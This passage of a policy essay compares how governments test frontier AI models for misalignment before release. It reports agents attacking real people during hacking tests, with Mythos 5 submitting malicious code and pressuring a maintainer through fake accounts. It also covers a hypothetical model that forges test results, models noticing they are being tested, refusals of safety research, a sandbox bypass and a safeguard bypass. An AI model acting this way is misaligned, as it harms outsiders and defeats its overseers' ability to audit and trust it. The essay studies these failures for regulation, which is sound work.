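Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research meant to reduce a model's autonomy. Some refusals included the argument that an AI should not take part in its own training without proper human oversight. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help UK AISI's staff with their real research. An open refusal is much less worrying than sabotage, because the researchers know that the work has not been done. But a developer would want to know that a model may refuse before relying on it for safety work.

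The researchers tried to measure whether the models noticed the test. When the models could reason before answering, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1 per cent of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its chain of thought, so this is weak evidence that it did not notice.

They also showed models records of simulated work and of the institute's own real use of Claude, and asked which was the test. When the records showed ordinary programming tasks, the best model was right 62 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The models did much better with the sabotage scenarios. The simulation was realistic enough, but the sensitive subject revealed that it was a test. Better simulations may not fix this, because few real users ask a model to help weaken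 its own tendency towards self-preservation.

Souly and colleagues claim only "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when confident it would not be caught, and that they tested a limited set of situations and one route to harm. Heron, the invented model that forges software tests when short of time, could easily pass this evaluation if it had no objection to safety research.

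### The attack during a cybersecurity test

In July 2026, UK AISI found a dangerous tendency in AI agents while testing their hacking ability. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to UK AISI. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

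Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tried to find out why. Mythos 5 had claimed that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. The researchers recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation and included up to 16 pieces of information showing or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

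Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. Yet when they asked it directly in the same situation, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An auditor who had only questioned Mythos 5 about right and wrong would have judged it far better than its behaviour justified.

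The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and these errors always favoured continuing the task. The researchers suspect that its training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information about its training to confirm this.

To see how common the problem was, they wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them. Each model had a permitted target and a record of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model then tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not.

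| Model | Attempts to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
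| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, but mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail. It might well behave worse where attacking was easier. The newest Claude models scored much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real.

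This alignment testing was thorough. The researchers could read the full chain of thought of every model, and Anthropic shared and discussed its own findings with them. A few researchers on each side could read complete transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. UK AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. But the investigation began only after Mythos 5 had targeted real people, and its report came out months after the incident, so it was not a pre-release audit.

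### What happens after a bad result

Before release, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. UK AISI also repeated its research-sabotage tests and found no sabotage.

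OpenAI published these findings in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, the day it released Astra. The later rate of 32 per cent comes from UK AISI's November report, and it is unclear why that rate is so much higher.

On September 28, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), however, describes Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. In OpenAI's own earlier simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

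Both findings could be correct, because a model can behave better on routine work and worse when it is stuck. OpenAI mostly replayed everyday programming work, whereas UK AISI gave Astra hard problems that earlier attempts had failed to solve. UK AISI's result also needs some caution, because Astra stated in 89 per cent of the November runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It might be more careful if it believed its targets were real, though Mythos 5 attacked a real person whom it had called simulated.

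OpenAI, rather than a regulator, decided which evidence mattered more for release. It said that its alignment evaluations overall "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public", even though Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI does require a model to pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation before staff can use it widely inside the company, but it created that requirement itself and can change it.

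No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of an alignment result from either institute. Government testing has had some effect on safeguards against misuse. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI described in October 2025 their work with both institutes to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. NIST's phrase "voluntary product improvements" fairly describes how the agreements work. If UK AISI found Heron's forgeries a week before launch, it could tell the developer and perhaps the public, but the developer could still launch on time.

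### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six governments and ten AI companies backed the broader Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the meeting and offered UK AISI's expertise, but Britain is not among the six governments.

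The French presidency said that evaluations should cover loss of control as well as malicious use, and that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Call goes further on both points than what is public about CAISI's agreements. If companies put their alignment results in the directory, outsiders could compare models much more easily.

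The Next Web reported in November that the Call commits signatories to outside testing only "where appropriate". Heron's developer could sign it, decide that outside testing was not appropriate for Heron, and still keep its word. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. The bilateral agreements are not binding either, but each at least names a government body with staff ready to test the model, while the Call does not specify who would test a model or when.

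### Access by consent and access by law

Supporters of voluntary agreements can point to the quality of the access. CAISI gets models without their usual safeguards, and UK AISI has read chains of thought that the public never sees. Developers may share more with a government partner that can't fine them. If testing were a legal duty, a company's lawyers would have reason to hand over only what the law required and to treat every question from the testers as a possible step towards a penalty. Anthropic might have been less willing to go through the Mythos 5 transcripts with UK AISI if each finding could have led to a fine.

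But this depends on the company's goodwill. In the sabotage study, UK AISI could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. By November 2026 it could read the reasoning of every model it investigated, including OpenAI's. Voluntary access has therefore improved, but it could also get worse. Suppose staff at Heron's developer have just found the forgeries, and the company learns that a rival will launch next week. An outside test would be most useful then, but the company would have strong reasons to give UK AISI two days instead of four weeks, or to withhold the chain of thought.

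Governments can also change their policies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that UK AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from AI safety in general towards national security, and argues that renaming the institute removed civil society's concerns from its scope. That criticism seems too strong for alignment, since the institute published its main alignment evaluations after the name changed. The paper also reports that the United States withdrew from commitments to joint testing, although CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. But no published term requires either institute to test for misalignment next year.

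Access required by law can be extensive. On paper, the European Commission can demand more than either institute is publicly known to have secured, but it has yet to show that it can use these powers well, while UK AISI has already produced detailed results. A law could also be combined with voluntary agreements. It could guarantee a minimum, such as 20 business days with the final model and its chain of thought, and companies could still offer more. Heron's developer could then give testers extra access, but it could no longer cut the test short because the results looked bad. An executive order of June 2026 has since set out a framework for early government access in the United States, but that framework is also officially voluntary.

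## The 2026 US order on early access and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that invites AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release and states that it creates no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed offline for almost three weeks. This is the clearest recent case of a government keeping frontier models off the market. Officials feared that people would misuse the models, but there is no public sign that officials considered whether the models were misaligned.

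### What the order provides

*Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold after consulting other officials.

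The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to the model, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before those partners receive it, rather than before the public release. If the developer of Heron, the invented model that forges test results, planned to give it to partners on March 31, 2027, officials could have it from March 1. But the order sets no minimum, so two days of access would also satisfy it. It also requires no interval between the partners' access and the public release.

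An earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. He expected the order to apply only to models much better at hacking than earlier ones.

Testers could do a useful alignment audit in 30 days, but the order gives them no reason to, because the threshold depends only on hacking ability. Heron can't break into a well-defended network, so the NSA would probably never designate it, no matter how often it lied.

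Section 3(c) states that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute anyway. However, the disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers, including export control, intact.

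### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

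The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

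Officials may have worried more about what else a bypass could make possible than about those particular vulnerabilities. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 as the same model with stronger safeguards.

### A new use of export law

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a power for the Commerce Department to inform a company that particular exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

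The stated concern matched the second ground. Lutnick wrote that the models might be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But he did not give the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible bypass.

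Commerce often sends private letters of this kind to stop chip sales to particular customers. This one was unusual because it treated the AI model itself as a controlled item and remote use of the model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software is not an export, and a bill in Congress would give it the power to control such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. If a court agreed on that point, the department could not use this method to withdraw a model again unless Congress changed the law.

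Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what evidence and criteria he had used and whether the department had followed the interagency process for controlling an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

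### What changed before the models returned

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic's one technical change had been to train a better classifier, a separate AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The new classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong".

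Lutnick's letter of June 30 says Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to tell it about malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement says the company will give officials early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and will assign its own engineers to help with the tests. The tests it describes are "independent capability evaluations" and attempts to get past the safeguards. It does not mention testing for deception or hidden goals.

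### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

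OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and had expected at most a staggered release. Instead, it launched the model on June 26 with around 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was acting at the government's request and did not want this to become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

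No export-control letter to OpenAI has become public, so the company may have been free to refuse. But it had just seen Anthropic forced to withdraw its best models, which may have discouraged it from refusing.

### Whether misalignment played any part

The terms on which Anthropic's models returned are strong evidence that officials were thinking about misuse. Mythos 5 had the weaker safeguards but came back first because approved organisations would be using it. Limiting access to trustworthy customers makes sense as a protection against hostile users, but it would not remove the danger of a model deceiving its users or attacking people on its own initiative, because the model would have the same tendencies whoever used it.

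The new classifier fits the same explanation, because it stops people from getting certain help from Fable 5 without changing what the model tends to do. Anthropic described no change to the underlying model. In OpenAI's case, Axios reported only that the administration was building a framework to test the security of new models.

The government could easily have missed an alignment problem as a result. Within weeks of its return, Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, with no hostile user involved. An alignment audit in June might have found this tendency, but the published terms for the model's return did not require one.

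### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He made the full argument in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that the government now influences what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when models are released to the public, and that companies take part in the "voluntary" framework knowing what happened to Anthropic. His later article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has seen it.

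Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used the phrase "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

The administration says that the framework is voluntary and that the order rules out a licensing requirement. Sacks's narrow reading supports this position, since it would mean that most new models never qualify for review. The administration can also treat the Anthropic letter as separate, an ordinary use of export law against a specific threat.

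Conner is plainly right about Anthropic, which for eighteen days needed a government licence to offer Fable 5 to foreign nationals and in practice could not offer it to anyone else. He is probably right about GPT-5.6 as well, because a request that follows a threat of criminal penalties is hard to refuse. The case that a general licensing system exists is weaker. A developer that ignored the framework would break no published rule and could start selling its model the same day. Officials would need a legal ground to withdraw it, and a court might reject the one they used in June. The government can still threaten to act against particular models, which gives companies a good reason to ask before releasing them.

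Conner also asks in the Lawfare article whether developers may share models with other governments. This matters for alignment audits because, under the June 12 letter, UK AISI's foreign staff would have needed a US licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

### A consequence without a known test

The agencies finished the framework around the end of July, but the White House told companies in August that it would not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

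Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the nonprofit's lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the text and its legal basis. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the administration withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

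The table sets out what is publicly known about the framework and about the export controls on Anthropic.

| Element | Voluntary framework | Export controls on Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Three days after release |
| Object | Hacking ability | Possible use by foreign military intelligence |
| Content | Classified | No published test |
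| Independence | The NSA's director decides which models qualify | Commerce decides, and its own centre tests the safeguards |
| Pass condition | None in the order | None published |
| Consequence | None stated for staying out | No access for foreign nationals without a licence, on pain of civil and criminal penalties |

No published rule made Anthropic's figure of 99 per cent a condition for passing. A figure of 95 per cent might have been enough, or Lutnick might have cared more about the promises, so another developer can't tell from this case what its own model would have to achieve. Anthropic can't be sure either, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

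The government could reasonably keep the test questions secret and still publish the required score. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points to older export rules on encryption, which stated the key length at which controls applied while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A similar rule for AI might name the hacking tasks that trigger a review.

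Even a published threshold would determine only which models the government reviews. The order calls for a level at which a model becomes "covered" but does not specify what result would allow or prevent its release. If officials tested Heron and objected to its forgeries, they could ask the developer to delay release, but the developer would have no published standard for how honest Heron had to be.

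Without a standard, outsiders also can't check whether officials treat companies equally. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reported speculation that the government had singled the company out. With a standard, Commerce could have responded by showing that it had applied the same test to every leading model.

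Doubts about the testers have since grown. CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former officials who said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

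The administration, which keeps its own framework secret, has been trying to limit the state laws that make developers publish theirs. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI regulation that he regards as burdensome. It directs the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court and ties some federal funding to states' AI legislation, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025). The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The order also told White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal policy that would override state laws, though Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the final text limited this request in ways an earlier draft did not.

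The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so each of these routes depends on a court, Congress or a state backing down. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete step the administration took. New York, Illinois and California have enacted new AI laws since the order, and California's SB 53 remains in force.

Congress could change this quickly. The pending FRONTIER Act would override the transparency rules in New York's law. Another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would introduce transparency duties, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to De Mooy. If Congress overrode the state laws without passing similar requirements, developers would no longer have to publish their safety frameworks under state law, and the federal framework might still be secret.

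## China's test before public release: fixed questions and numerical pass marks

Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company normally has to test it with questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The European and American laws on frontier models contain no comparable pass mark. But the Chinese test checks the content of a model's answers, including whether they are politically acceptable, so it would probably miss a hidden goal or a habit of resisting correction.

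### Which services must go through it

The test's legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they would not cover agents that run only inside a company, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

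Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, in practice this covers public-facing generative AI in general, including ordinary chatbots and image generators. Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024.

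Article 17 sets no deadline, and the older rules on recommendation algorithms that it refers to let companies file up to ten working days after launch. But for generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs a stricter procedure before launch. The company submits its own assessment and test questions, and gives provincial officials accounts to try the model. The officials can send the model back for more training, several times over, until the CAC is satisfied.

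Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers' observations that many firms now merely register their assessments. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, since a company that can't launch without the regulator's acceptance effectively needs a licence.

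It is hard to know how often the procedure keeps a model off the market, because the government publishes only successful filings and a company doesn't formally fail but can adjust its model and try again. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 435 applications had completed local registration, a separate route for products that call a model already on file. The filed services include DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

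### The questions and the pass marks

The figures come from a technical standard. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first version, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the successor, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which has been in force since November 1, 2025. Both versions use the same main figures.

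| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000, checked by people, and 1,000, checked by software | At least 90% acceptable in each sample |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and spreading false and harmful information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Most of the others concern business law and personal rights such as privacy. The question bank must include at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the rest.

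The limit on needless refusals stops a developer from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The model has to answer ordinary questions on topics such as China's political system and history. An alignment test would need a similar limit. Without one, Heron, the invented model that forges test results when short of time, could pass by refusing every task with a deadline, even though this would make it useless.

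The provider writes the questions and runs the test, or hires another organisation to run it. Under TC260-003, the company's legal representative and the people in charge of the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report on an in-house test. The CAC then does its own testing. The content of that testing is secret, but the lawyers all expected it to focus on what the model says. This second test matters because a developer could train its model to do well on the questions it wrote.

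### How binding the figures are

The "T" in GB/T means that the standard is recommended, whereas a plain GB standard is mandatory, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026). In the 2025 standard, only the 90 per cent mark for content is in the main text, while the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". TC260-003 listed them as requirements, but a provider could report that it had missed one if it explained why, and the report would then conclude that it had partially met them.

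A company that needs the CAC's acceptance still has a strong reason to follow a recommended standard, particularly one written to support the filing procedure. The binding force comes from the Interim Measures and the regulator's control over launches. A score of 90 per cent may not be enough, because officials may object to something they find in their own test.

The table compares these arrangements with the six elements of an alignment audit requirement.

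| Element | China's rules in practice |
| --- | --- |
| Timing | Before public launch, with a new in-house assessment after important updates |
| Object | The content of answers, and whether the model refuses the right questions |
| Content | 31 risks, minimum question banks and sample sizes |
| Independence | The provider or its contractor tests first, then the regulator |
| Pass condition | 90% acceptable answers, 95% correct refusals, at most 5% needless refusals |
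| Consequence | The CAC can withhold acceptance, and authorities can suspend a service for serious violations |

China therefore has most of what an alignment audit requirement would need, including a numerical pass mark, whereas signatories of the EU Code choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. The main gap is that China's test examines a model's answers and not its actions. Heron would probably pass, because it would say that an engineer may not forge test results, even though it might later forge them itself. Mythos 5 showed the same mismatch between answers and actions in UK AISI's tests.

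TC260-003 told providers to "exercise caution" towards AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, but included no test for this. The 2025 standard dropped the instruction. Its closest remaining requirement is that providers regularly check models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. For example, a model could be trained to sabotage code whenever its input contains a certain phrase. Under the reference method, an assessor reviews only the company's technical plans and its records of these checks, and there is no pass mark for the model.

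### What a 90 per cent mark tolerates

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still meet a 90 per cent pass mark. The sample is large enough to enforce that limit. If the answers are independent, a model that fails 12 per cent of the time has only about a 3 per cent chance of passing, and one that fails 8 per cent of the time has a more than 99 per cent chance.

The same mark would be far too lenient for deception. The original Heron, which forged results in one run out of five, would fail. But the retrained Heron, which forges them in 2 per cent of runs, would pass, with about 20 forgeries in 1,000 runs where the mark allows 100. If customers gave it 100,000 similar tasks a day, it would forge about 2,000 results daily.

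Suppose a legislature instead set the limit at one forgery in 10,000 runs. A model that forged results in one run in 1,000, ten times the limit, would still have about a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1,000) of producing no forgeries in a sample of 1,000 runs.

If a model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance that it completes *n* runs without misbehaving is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below the limit, *n* must be large enough that a model exactly at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing every run without misbehaving. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, 0.9999^*n* must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999, or about 30,000 runs.

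| Limit on misbehaviour | Runs needed, with no failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If the rule allowed one failure, the test would need about 47,000 runs, and allowing two would require about 63,000. The law would have to set the number of runs and allowed failures in advance. Otherwise, a developer could respond to each failure by adding runs until the model passed.

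A zero-failure rule would also reject many models that meet the limit. A model that misbehaves once in 20,000 runs, half the permitted rate, has about a 78 per cent chance of misbehaving at least once in 30,000 runs. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would have to misbehave no more than about once in 285,000 runs. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring a much larger test that allows some failures, but developers would have to pay for it.

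Someone also has to read the transcripts. At ten minutes each, 30,000 would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Auditors would almost certainly have AI models do most of the reading. If these models missed half of all forgeries, 30,000 apparently clean runs would support an upper limit on the forgery rate of only 1 in 5,000.

### Why 30,000 clean runs may not be enough

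The calculation assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of the situations the model will face in use. Repeating one scenario 30,000 times would measure Heron's behaviour in that scenario very precisely, but wouldn't show how it behaves in others. Requiring a minimum number of questions for each risk, as China does, is a sensible way to force some variety. A law on alignment audits could similarly require a minimum number of scenarios for each kind of misbehaviour, such as forging results or disabling a monitor.

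Varied scenarios could still be unrealistic, and the wording of their instructions can also determine whether a model passes. Under a 1 per cent limit on attacks against outside targets, GPT-6 Astra would have failed UK AISI's original simulation but passed the version with clearer instructions, so the law would have to specify how explicit the instructions may be.

A larger sample also doesn't help with models that recognise a test. If Heron behaves honestly whenever it suspects a simulation, more runs will measure its behaviour under observation more precisely without improving the estimate of how it behaves with customers.

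### China's plans for loss of control

Chinese officials have begun to address loss of human control over AI, which the question banks leave out. In September 2024, a safety framework released under the CAC's guidance warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. The second version, from September 2025, added a principle of "preventing loss of control". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about this risk among Chinese experts. Neither version of the framework appears to contain a test that a model must pass before release.

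In May 2026, the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. But a developer could build better monitoring without measuring how often its agent misbehaves.

On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems. The Standard reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed a UK AISI sandbox in August. A high score on the Chinese question bank would not have revealed the risk of such a bypass.

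China still has no unified national AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on November 3, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, announced that the government would speed up work on a comprehensive law and create safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and would get transition periods. The reported plans are meant to prevent loss of control but include no specific test for it.

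A mandatory standard for AI agents is more likely to lead to an alignment audit requirement. China's standards authority approved the drafting of the standard in July 2026, according to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026), a report carried by Xinhua. The standard will cover agents offered to the public, and the drafters are supposed to write requirements that testers can check and regulators can use to control market access. The report lists "intent deviation" among the dangers, along with misuse of tools and loss of control over permissions.

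A test for intent deviation could come close to an alignment audit if it measured how often an agent departs from what its user asked. The drafters may instead concentrate on conventional security. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a 2026 standards-body report on agents dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, although it also proposed limits on agents' autonomy. If the drafters include a pass mark for intent deviation, they will have to decide what rate to allow, and a sample of 1,000 will be enough only if that rate is fairly high.

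## Arguments for and against writing the tests and the pass mark into law

European and American legislators, unlike Chinese regulators, have mostly asked frontier developers to choose their own tests and publish some information about them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus around this approach, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

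Defenders of existing law argue that alignment is too hard to measure, that fixed tests go out of date, that disclosure should come first, and that testing costs too much. These are fairly good reasons not to set a numerical pass mark yet, but much weaker reasons not to require an audit.

### Whether anyone can measure alignment well enough

In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. It objected that legislators would be imposing the most important requirements, including third-party audits, when the methods those requirements rely on "do not yet exist".

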